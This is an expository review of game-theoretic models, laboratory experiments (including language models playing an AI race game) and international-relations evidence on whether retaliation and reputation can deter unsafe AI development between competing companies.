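Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race between two developers. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A developer that plays safe moves at speed 1 and pays c for its safety work. One that plays unsafe moves at a higher speed s and pays nothing. Without monitoring, one developer's payoffs per round are these:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
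|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Developer plays unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs are 1.0 and 0.6 in the top row and 2.4 and 2.0 in the bottom row. Recent experiments, including *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), have reused these Deadlock payoffs.

A developer that responds to corner-cutting by cutting corners itself lowers its rival's income from 2.4 to 2.0, which is still twice what the rival would get from mutual restraint. This retaliation can therefore leave the rival worse off than mutual restraint only through the other two parts of the model. One is a final prize B, which goes to the first developer to complete W steps, or to both equally if they tie. The other is the risk pᵣ that a developer who always plays unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

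The simulated population usually has 100 developers. Developer 1 copies developer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where f₁ and f₂ are their average payoffs per round and β measures how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. If β is 0.1 and developer 2 earns 10 more per round, the probability is 73%. Occasionally a developer tries another strategy at random. In a large population, whichever of two strategies earns more when half the developers follow each is more likely to displace the other.

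### When the prize is near

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. Some developers always play safe and some always play unsafe. Conditionally safe developers play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move.

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so that market income hardly matters. With a 60% risk and no monitoring, the formulas give these average payoffs per round:

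| | Against always safe | Against conditionally safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Conditionally safe | 51.0 | 51.0 | 2.0 |
| Always unsafe | 61.0 | 60.8 | 30.8 |

Developers earn 51 each if all are safe and 31 if all are unsafe. A single unsafe developer among safe ones earns 61, so others copy it. Conditionally safe developers fare little better than those that are always safe. After one safe round against an unsafe rival, they are half a step behind and never catch up, so they lose the whole prize. Their retaliation lowers the rival's payoff of 61 by 0.2.

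When the prize far outweighs the other payoffs, both safe strategies displace corner-cutting only if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5. The developers would earn more by all playing safe once pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% for the same s. Between 33% and 78%, corner-cutting spreads even though it leaves them worse off. With five developers instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain a corner-cutter that wins.

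*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows how sharp the change is in an earlier version of the model. The population spent 81% of the time in the state where everyone cut corners when the risk was 75%, but almost none when it was 90%.

Retaliation fails in this model because a head start of half a step decides the race. If a conditionally safe developer that matched its rival's speed had an even chance of winning the prize, the corner-cutter would expect about 31 per round instead of 61, less than the 51 it could get by playing safe. The same kind of retaliation works in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a rival responds before any lead opens up.

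### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, and nearly all of a developer's income comes from the market. Conditional safety does well in this case. At a 60% risk, a conditionally safe developer that meets a corner-cutter gets 0.6 in the first round and 2.0 in each later one. The corner-cutter also gets 2.0 in the later rounds, but the risk of losing everything reduces this to 0.8 on average, less than the 1.0 that two safe developers each earn.

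Copying the rival mainly protects the developer that does it. Its income rises from 0.6 to 2.0, while the corner-cutter's average income falls only from 0.97 to 0.8.

Han and colleagues also let others discover unsafe conduct with some probability in each round. A developer caught this way earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. Their formulas give the following thresholds for the risk of a setback:

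| Chance of detection per round | Conditional safety displaces corner-cutting | Unconditional safety displaces corner-cutting | Developers earn more if all play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 25% | Above 64% | Above 50% |
| 25% | Above 23% | Above 40% | Above 47% |
| 50% | Above 17% | At any risk | Above 33% |

A developer does better by responding to its rival when monitoring is weak, but strong monitoring makes it better to stay safe and take the market whenever the rival is caught cutting corners. In the 2019 simulations with a 75% risk, developers in the distant race cut corners between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on the chance of detection.

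However, the success of conditional safety depends on the doubtful assumption that a setback can hit the corner-cutter but not the conditionally safe developer, who has also cut corners in every round except the first. Han and colleagues also analyse a variant in which a setback ruins both. Without detection, the threshold for conditional safety in this variant rises from 25% to 50%, the level at which developers would earn more by all playing safe anyway. If the danger from AI falls on everyone, the variant is the better guide, and retaliation in kind achieves less than the original result suggests.

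### Paying to slow a rival down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a different punishment for the near race. A punisher always plays safe and slows down any rival that cut corners in the previous round, which also slows the punisher. In practice, punishing a rival could mean reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate with it.

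First suppose that the punisher loses as much speed as its rival. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Speed that each side loses | Risk above which punishers displace corner-cutters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

At a loss of 1.0, the punisher stops and the rival's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The rival still wins the whole prize, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so it earns less per round. At a loss of 1.5, neither moves and nobody wins. Punishers then take over throughout the range in which cutting corners leaves developers worse off. Even very wasteful punishment can therefore promote safety in this model, whereas in the usual models of cooperation, punishment has to do little harm to the punisher relative to the harm it does to the target.

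Punishment has a much stronger effect when the punisher loses little speed. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1.0 from its rival, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher reaches the prize first, after about 142 rounds, and its payoff averages about 72 per round. Punishers can then displace corner-cutters at any level of risk.

Han and colleagues call this over-regulation when the risk is below 33%, because the developers would earn more if they all cut corners. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it in 67 rounds instead of 100. Averaged per round, the prize is then worth 75 to each instead of 50, and the extra 25 justifies up to a one-in-three chance of losing everything. This is a narrow standard for what is beneficial, because it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If outsiders also suffer, or if finishing a third sooner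 is worth less than it is in the model, much less of the behavior that punishment suppresses is beneficial.

Developers can also give up some of their own speed to speed up a safe partner. Such rewards help against developers that cut corners only if the partner gains more speed than the giver loses, and developers that reward always earn less than safe ones that accept rewards without giving any. Rewarders therefore stay rare, but they can help start a shift towards safety. They do not suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. When both rewarding and punishing were available, punishment prevailed.

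Punishers have a similar problem with free riders. When every developer is safe, punishers earn exactly as much as developers that never punish, so non-punishers can gradually become common without anyone deciding to stop enforcing the standard. Corner-cutters can then spread again until punishers return.

### Punishing only those who break a pledge

A developer may not know whether a given risk is worth taking, but it can punish all unsafe conduct without knowing. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can pledge in advance to play safe. The pledge binds only if both sides make it, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. Punishers in this model play safe with a partner that also pledges and keeps its word, but cut corners against anyone that refuses to pledge.

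Five strategies compete:

- punishers
- developers that pledge and keep their word but never punish
- developers that pledge and cheat
- developers that refuse to pledge and cut corners openly
- developers that refuse to pledge but play safe anyway

In the near race, open corner-cutters dominate when the risk is low, punishers when it is intermediate, and safe developers that make no pledge when it is high. This holds whether a punisher gives up 0.3 or 1.0 of its own speed to take 1.0 from its rival.

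Compared with punishing all unsafe conduct, punishing only developers who break a safety pledge prevents over-regulation when punishing is a small burden on the punisher, and reduces corner-cutting when it is a large one. Developers who cut corners without pledging escape punishment, but they lose the benefit of a safe partner because punishers race against them. Developers who pledge and then cut corners are a problem only when the burden of punishing is large, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging their public reputation. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

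These pledges are unusually easy to enforce because each developer knows who has pledged and sees every breach by the next round. In a secret race, developers that broke their pledge would keep its benefits for longer.

### Unequal developers

In all of these simulations, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about 1,000 developers on a network, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. Each developer either always plays safe or always plays unsafe, so the study examines how developers influence one another but doesn't model retaliation.

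On a square grid where every developer has the same number of neighbours, the results barely differ from those of a mixed population. But corner-cutting becomes much less common on networks with a few highly connected developers and many poorly connected ones. A well-connected developer collects earnings from many races, so its neighbours tend to copy it. If it plays safe, they do too and it keeps earning well, but if it cuts corners, they follow and its earnings fall.

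In the near race, making the best-connected developers always play safe pulled many others towards safety. In the distant race, making only the best-connected developer do so, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone play safe in most runs. This held even when the risk was low enough that developers would have earned more by cutting corners.

The benefit of unequal connections nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours. The benefit therefore arises because developers with many neighbours earn more in total, which makes others more likely to copy them. The few companies at the front of the AI race all compete with one another, so they resemble the mixed population more than a network with a dominant centre. The result applies better to a leading company's influence over the many smaller companies around it.

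### Copying instead of reasoning

Corner-cutting declines in the simulations only because developers switch to strategies that earn more, not because they expect punishment. The models can therefore show whether a developer gains more than it loses by punishing others, but not whether the threat of punishment deters corner-cutting.

Suppose the risk is 50% and a punisher gives up 1.0 of its own speed to take 1.0 from its rival. A developer facing this punisher averages 27 per round if it cuts corners and 51 if it plays safe. It would play safe if it knew the punisher's reputation and thought ahead. In the simulation it cuts corners anyway, and punishers are unlikely to take over because that requires a risk above 60%. In this respect, the models understate the effect a reputation for retaliation could have.

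The simulations also make deterrence too easy in other ways. Every punisher sees its rival's last move correctly and responds in the next round. Simulated developers learn by copying one another, which takes many races and enough survivors to learn from, but a handful of real companies may run the decisive race only once.

The only form of reputation in these models is a developer's reaction to moves it has just seen. A developer's next rival learns nothing about how it treated the last one. The evolutionary analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy of cutting corners first and then copying the rival, but this too depends only on the current rival's moves.

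### Models with explicit reputations

In some recent models, information about a developer does spread, but the power to punish it lies with its customers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can buy media reports on whether a developer is safe, and they refuse products that the media flag. Suppose a sale is worth 0.4 to the developer and safety costs it 0.1. If all users follow the reports, a developer earns more by being safe as long as the reports are right more than 62.5% of the time.

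Users do not keep reading the reports, however. When all developers are safe and reports are 90% accurate and cost 0.1, a user gets a payoff of 0.26 by following the reports and 0.4 by adopting everything. Users therefore stop reading, unsafe developers spread, and reading becomes worthwhile again only when about 18% of developers are unsafe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that this cycle repeats. They also tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt AI. In simulations with occasional random experimentation, the population could escape that state.

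Two related models also include regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) finds that factual reporting about developers can make hard regulation unnecessary. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and adjust their trust, but unsafe developers can persist or even dominate if enforcement is weak.

The closest model to a group of developers judging one another comes from outside the AI race. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies groups whose members decide whether to cooperate by looking at everyone's reputation. Under every stable rule that sustains cooperation, members help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop if even one has a bad one. If companies that share safety research followed such a rule, one company's breach would end the sharing for all of them, including those that had kept to the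 standard.

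## Experiments with people and language models

Unlike the simulated developers, people can foresee a rival's response and hold back because of it. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which people played the race game for money.

### People in the AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. The Deadlock payoffs and the speeds (1 step for Safe, 1.5 for Unsafe) were the same as in the simulations. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After each round, both players saw each other's move,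 progress, earnings and risk.

Choosing Unsafe also gave a player a private risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected more Safe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

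People responded to the risk far less than theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, with strong selection, the evolutionary model of this game predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. In the riskiest version, a winner who had played Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The most consistent predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.64 in their fullest regressions. For a participant who had just played Safe, an effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

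The size of this effect is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant in one regression and not significant in another. But participants who had just played Unsafe themselves were, according to the estimates, slightly more likely to do it again if they were ahead.

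These results suggest that people often respond to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own, but the reason is unclear. An Unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did, so the round's payoffs cannot explain why a rival's Unsafe move made participants more likely to play Unsafe themselves. They may have wanted to punish the rival, to keep up in the race, or to stop being the only one playing Safe.

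Whatever the motive, the response was too weak to deter much. A participant who switched from Safe to Unsafe immediately gained 1.4 points and half a step. If the switch made the rival 15 percentage points more likely to play Unsafe in the next round, the participant lost an average of only 0.06 points and 0.075 steps of lead. Repeated responses would add to that loss, but a player who understood these odds would have had little reason to fear the rival's response.

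Each participant ran a single race against an anonymous rival, so the experiment did not test the effect of a reputation carried from one rival to the next. Participants started with no known record and could not retaliate to impress a future rival.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported what happened when seven language models played the game against copies of themselves. The researchers compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human experiment. They also fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions, to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move. The last column gives the share of predictive weight that fell on the rival's previous move:

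| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its next move was only weakly related to its rival's last one. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people, but its moves followed its rival's about as closely as people's did. The figure for how closely Claude Opus 5 followed its rival is misleading, because the model played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high. Since it was playing a copy of itself, its rival's move mainly reflected the level of risk.

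The models also responded differently to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini-3-Flash's share of Unsafe moves fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. In races with three, four and five players, the two GPT models tested showed no steady trend as the number of rivals grew.

The study also tested whether a model could follow the game, using 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time, worked out how a move would change that state 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model can therefore recall the rules but fail to keep track of the race, though these results do not show whether the seven models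 understood it.

Superficial changes to the game's description also affected play. In one test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's moves when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

This is weak evidence about how AI companies would behave. The models had nothing to lose and no reputation with their rivals, and a sentence in their instructions could outweigh the incentives of the game. Telling a model to act as an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, rather than the smallest, raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company's conduct depends instead on its managers, investors and staff.

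### Direct tests of a reputation for toughness

Economists have tested reputation more directly with games in which each new opponent sees how a player treated earlier ones. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each decides whether to lend. Most borrowers earn more from a single loan by defaulting, but a few earn more by repaying, and lenders cannot tell which kind they face. An ordinary borrower therefore has a reason to repay early loans so that later lenders will lend, just as an ordinary chain store has a reason to fight early competitors so that later ones will stay out.

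David Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (a different Schmidt from the one who studied games with conflicting interests), gives the payoffs for one version of this experiment. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, −100 if the borrower defaults, and 10 if it doesn't lend, so it should lend only if it thinks repayment is at least 79% likely. A third of the borrowers in this version preferred to repay. By the same reasoning as in the chain-store game, the first four lenders should lend, and later ones should lend only some of the time.

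Camerer and Weigelt found that, after many repetitions, people played roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying until later in the game. They suggest that lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that there was a 17% chance, on top of the share the experimenters had set, that a borrower would prefer to repay. In the version above, this belief would raise the number of lenders who should always lend from four to either five or six.

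Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, found a more serious problem. With the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt, they obtained much the same results. When they changed what borrowers could earn, people's behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade beliefs could not explain the discrepancy, and the size of the belief needed to fit Camerer and Weigelt's data didn't match the new data. The theory can therefore describe one game well and still predict poorly when the incentives change.

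Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. A monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. "Weak" monopolists earned more in the current round by giving way, and "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, as the theory predicts, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. People seem to suspect on their own that some players will fight regardless, which partly answers the objection that a theorist has to choose the right small doubt. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions. Half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had never backed down still fought in the seventh of eight rounds, when only one entrant was left to deter.

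### Four challengers or eight

In Kreps and Wilson's model, deterrence depends on how many challenges lie ahead. Tingley and Walter (2011) tested this with students at Princeton in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*. Some defenders faced four entrants and others eight, and everyone knew the number. One third of defenders were "committed", meaning they always earned more by fighting. An uncommitted defender got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Each entrant saw how the defender had answered earlier challenges. Participants played the whole sequence four times.

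An uncommitted defender loses 90 points by fighting and gains 140 if this keeps the next entrant out. Fighting therefore breaks even if the next entrant stays out about 64% of the time, which is why the theory has 36% of entrants challenging a defender who has never backed down, once defenders have begun to give way some of the time. The results differed from the theory mainly at the start:

| | Theory | Experiment |
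|---|---|---|
| First of four entrants challenges | 36% | More than 80% |
| First of eight entrants challenges | 0% | A large majority |
| Uncommitted defender fights the first of eight | 100% | Less than half |
| Later entrants challenge a defender who has never backed down | 36% | Close to 36% |
| Uncommitted defender fights when there is only one entrant | 0% | 8% |

A reputation for fighting deterred entrants. Those who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge that defender, and most of them did. From the third entrant on, most entrants did not challenge defenders who had never backed down. Uncommitted defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones.

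The number of future challenges mattered much less than the theory predicts. In theory, defenders facing eight entrants should fight the first one more often than defenders facing four, but they fought it 24 percentage points less often. But when there was only one entrant, almost no uncommitted defenders fought. People evidently cared whether they had a future reputation to protect, but did not calculate how much it was worth. Like Jung and colleagues' monopolists, they kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, well after it had stopped being worthwhile. If AI developers behave similarly, deterrence may last until later in a race than the theory implies, but it will take longer to establish.

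Individual defenders differed widely. Nearly half never tried to build a reputation, while many others fought almost every time. One participant's advice was to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time", which is correct for a single round but lowers the total payoff over eight. Experience helped somewhat, but after four repetitions uncommitted defenders still gave way to the first of eight entrants about half the time.

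The high rate of early challenges made sense if entrants expected many defenders to give way, as many did. Some entrants may also have challenged out of a sense of fairness, since staying out gave the entrant 95 points and the defender 300. Rivals might similarly resent a dominant developer and challenge it even when they expected to gain nothing.

### How far the results extend to other games

Retaliation was unusually simple in these experiments because the defender chose only between fighting and giving way. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think this severely limits what Jung and colleagues' results imply about real markets. They also note that no experimental design reliably produces predatory pricing, in which a firm sets prices below cost to drive out a competitor. In games with more options, people may not discover the costly retaliation that a two-option game offers them directly.

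Retaliation is easier to produce when it benefits the one retaliating. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied a monopolist that could respond to a competitor's entry by cutting its price to a level still above cost. When no policy restricted these cuts, the threat of them discouraged entry, and monopolists could charge the full monopoly price. This supports the distinction between threats that a developer would want to carry out anyway, such as matching a rival's speed, and threats that are credible only because of its reputation.

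There is less evidence on reputations for conditional retaliation. According to Tingley and Walter, Russell Cooper and colleagues (1996) tested whether such a reputation explains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. In theory, a player can pretend to be someone who always copies the other's last move, to sustain cooperation until near the end. This kind of pretending explained relatively little of what people did. Cooper and colleagues suggested that a model that also included altruism and limits on reasoning would fit better.

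### Retaliation when moves can go wrong

In the chain-store experiments, everyone saw exactly what the defender had chosen. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's chosen move was sometimes reversed, so a defection could be an accident. When the payoffs made sustained cooperation possible, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players using them did not retaliate against a first defection. Many were also forgiving, with players trying to return to cooperation after punishing.

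The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why leniency can help. Suppose one move in ten comes out as the opposite of what the player chose. Two players who each copy the other's last move will copy accidental moves back and forth, so in the long run they defect half the time and average 2.25 points a round. If both instead retaliate only after two defections in a row, they defect about 11% of the time, mostly by accident, and average about 2.9 points.

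Leniency would similarly protect developers from false alarms. If these occur in one round in ten, a developer that waits for two alarms in a row before retaliating will first retaliate wrongly after about 110 rounds on average, instead of ten.

But a rival that knows about this leniency can exploit it. Without accidents, a rival can defect every other round against a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row, and average 4 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from steady restraint. Schelling called this problem salami tactics. A developer could respond by counting breaches over a longer period, or by excusing only rivals with good records.

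David Schmidt worked out how the second approach could arise in the lending game. A payment may not arrive because the borrower meant to default or because it got lost in the post. A lender might therefore give a reliable borrower more time but send a debt collector to one with a poor record. Suppose each move goes wrong 5% of the time and ordinary borrowers always intend to default. With the payoffs above, the last lender lends only if it is at least 82% sure that the borrower is honest. A lender that was 99% sure before a missed payment is still 84% sure afterward and lends again, but one that was 90% sure is then only 32% sure and refuses.

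In this model, a single bad result need not destroy a strong reputation. A developer could likewise give the benefit of the doubt to a rival with a long record of restraint, without encouraging breaches by rivals that have no such record. Schmidt compared the model and several alternatives with data from the earlier lending experiments. Some fitted quite well, but the corrections they needed, such as the rate of errors or the strength of homemade beliefs, varied in size between experiments, so their values cannot be carried over to a new setting.

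### A few companies with very large stakes

Most tests of toughness give the defender a new challenger in each round. In Kreps and Wilson's theory, a single rival making every challenge would behave the same way. But *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* found that players building a reputation faced significantly more challenges from a single long-run opponent than from a series of short-run ones, in both chain-store and buyer-seller games.

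The study's explanation is that a player's past behaviour predicted its future behaviour better than it should under the theory, so challengers could learn something valuable by testing the player. A one-time challenger takes the risk of a test but only others can use the information, whereas a long-run rival can use it in every later round. A developer trying to build a reputation among three or four permanent rivals should therefore expect them to test it often.

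Inexperience may also lead to more early tests. Camerer and Weigelt's participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts only after many repetitions, and Tingley and Walter's defenders learned over several games to fight the first entrant more often. AI executives have experience of other kinds of competition, but their companies may go through the decisive part of this race only once, with no chance to practise it first.

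The laboratory stakes were tiny. Tingley and Walter paid participants between $18 and $30, and the prize in the AI race game was £2. A company with billions of dollars at risk would probably think further ahead than a student who takes 160 points in every round, so it should be more likely to build a reputation when that is worthwhile. But a larger prize also makes defection more tempting. Experimenters also cannot expose participants to a disaster that would ruin everyone. In the AI race game, participants who responded to an Unsafe move with one of their own raised only their own risk, so the results cannot show whether people would still retaliate if doing so endangered everyone.

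Companies also decide differently from individuals. Most of Tingley and Walter's defenders regularly fought or regularly gave way, so a company's response might depend heavily on who runs it. A board or a team of advisers could correct an executive who ignored the future, or stop one who wanted to take a loss now in order to retaliate. Tingley and Walter warn against applying their results directly to heads of state, though they note that Princeton students, like political leaders, have been through a highly competitive selection process.

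The laboratory conditions were also unusually favorable to reputation. Entrants knew that one third of defenders were committed to fighting, and they saw how the defender had answered every earlier challenge. An AI developer's rivals have to guess how likely it is to be committed to retaliating, and they may never learn how it answered earlier challenges. The experiments show that a visible record of retaliation can deter people under those laboratory conditions, but none of them put a player with such a record into a race for a decisive prize. Researchers could cheaply test whether such a record deters rivals in a race by letting participants in the AI race game change partners and see how each new partner had responded to Unsafe moves.

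## The record between states

Governments have often fought to protect their reputations. In 1965, a US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, according to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*. Political scientists disagree about whether such reputations are worth having. They mostly study reputations for resolve, which are beliefs about how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. A reputation for retaliation is similar because it is also a belief that an actor will accept losses rather than let a challenge pass.

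### The case against fighting for reputation

Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. The argument begins with how people explain one another's behaviour. Observers tend to attribute conduct they dislike to an actor's character, and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. What they learn from a state's behaviour therefore depends on whose side it is on:

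| | The state stands firm | The state backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Its adversaries conclude | It is resolute | It had little choice this time |
| Its allies conclude | It had little choice this time | It is irresolute |

By this reasoning, a state does not hurt its reputation with adversaries by backing down or improve its reputation with allies by standing firm. Mercer compared this theory with deterrence theory in a series of crises before the First World War. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes the conclusion as harsh: a state cannot acquire the reputation for resolve that it wants.

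The top left cell of the table is an exception that matters for deterrence. If Mercer is right about how people judge adversaries, an AI developer's rivals would see its retaliation as a sign of character but attribute its failures to retaliate to circumstances. Its reputation for retaliating would then fade more slowly than in models where rivals learn from both.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, also reached a sceptical conclusion, by studying how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s. They believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a book by Press, found the same pattern in American and British judgements of Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. Leaders considered what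 the other side could do and what it had at stake, and they could believe a threat from a state that had bluffed before.

### What crisis records leave out

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that the sceptics looked for reputation where it is hardest to see. Leaders may base their view of a rival's interests on its past conduct and then mention only the interests. Saddam Hussein, for example, thought that the United States would not accept heavy casualties to overthrow him. He drew this lesson partly from the American withdrawal from Lebanon after US marines were killed there in 1983, according to War on the Rocks. A historian could classify his judgement as one about American interests and miss that it was based partly on past American conduct.

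Reputation should also matter most before a crisis begins. Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which prevents challenges from arising, from immediate deterrence, which makes a challenger back down once a crisis has started. During a crisis, leaders can watch troop movements and negotiations, so they rely less on the past. Argentina's foreign minister in 1982, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonies rather than fight, and this belief contributed to the decision to invade the Falkland Islands. A study limited to the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of British forces would find no direct evidence of this belief.

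Crisis records also suffer from selection, because a state with a strong reputation faces fewer challenges, and mostly from opponents who care a great deal. In a hypothetical set of 100 resolute and 100 irresolute states, five of the resolute states face a challenge, each from a highly motivated opponent, and three prevail. Twenty of the irresolute states face a challenge, often from a half-hearted opponent, and twelve prevail. Both groups win 60% of their crises. A historian who read only the records of those 25 crises would conclude that reputation made no difference, although it had prevented three quarters of the challenges that the resolute states would otherwise have faced.

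Leaders' own choices add to the bias. If they avoid backing down when it would badly damage their reputation, the cases in which they do back down are the ones where it does the least damage.

### What happened after states backed down

To avoid these problems, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted challenges across all states instead of reading the records of a few crises. Their data cover 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, from threats of force to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently backed down.

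They gave a state a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and achieved its full aims. They left out ambiguous outcomes such as stalemates. The measure starts at 1 in the year after the dispute and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero. They controlled for military power, alliances, distance, democracy and, in most of the tests, how many disputes the target had been in over the past ten years. The last control matters because a state that is often in disputes has more occasions to back down and also faces more challenges.

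| State's recent record | Chance of a new challenge, compared with a state with no such record in ten years |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year | More than 2 times as high |
| Backed down last year, counting only challenges from other states than the one it yielded to | About 1.6 times as high |
| Backed down over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
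| Fought and won last year | About a third lower |

Without the control for past disputes, the figure in the first row rises to more than 2.5. The effect also held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a different dataset of crises and when they allowed for lasting differences between pairs of states. The evidence for an effect of a good reputation is weaker, because that effect disappears without the control for past disputes.

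The second and third rows show how far a reputation spreads. When a state backed down, states that had only watched became more likely to challenge it, but the increase was smaller than for the state it had yielded to. Backing down over issues other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. An AI developer that ignores a rival's shortened safety tests might therefore expect more shortened tests, especially from that rival, before it sees breaches of an unrelated standard.

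Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that these figures measure the outcomes of disputes, not what states believed about each other's resolve. They may show only that states that are good at winning disputes face fewer of them. This matters to a leader deciding whether to fight, because a temporary weakness, such as turmoil at home, could both make a state back down and attract the next challenge. In that case, fighting would not have prevented the challenge. The statistical controls account for lasting differences between states better than temporary ones.

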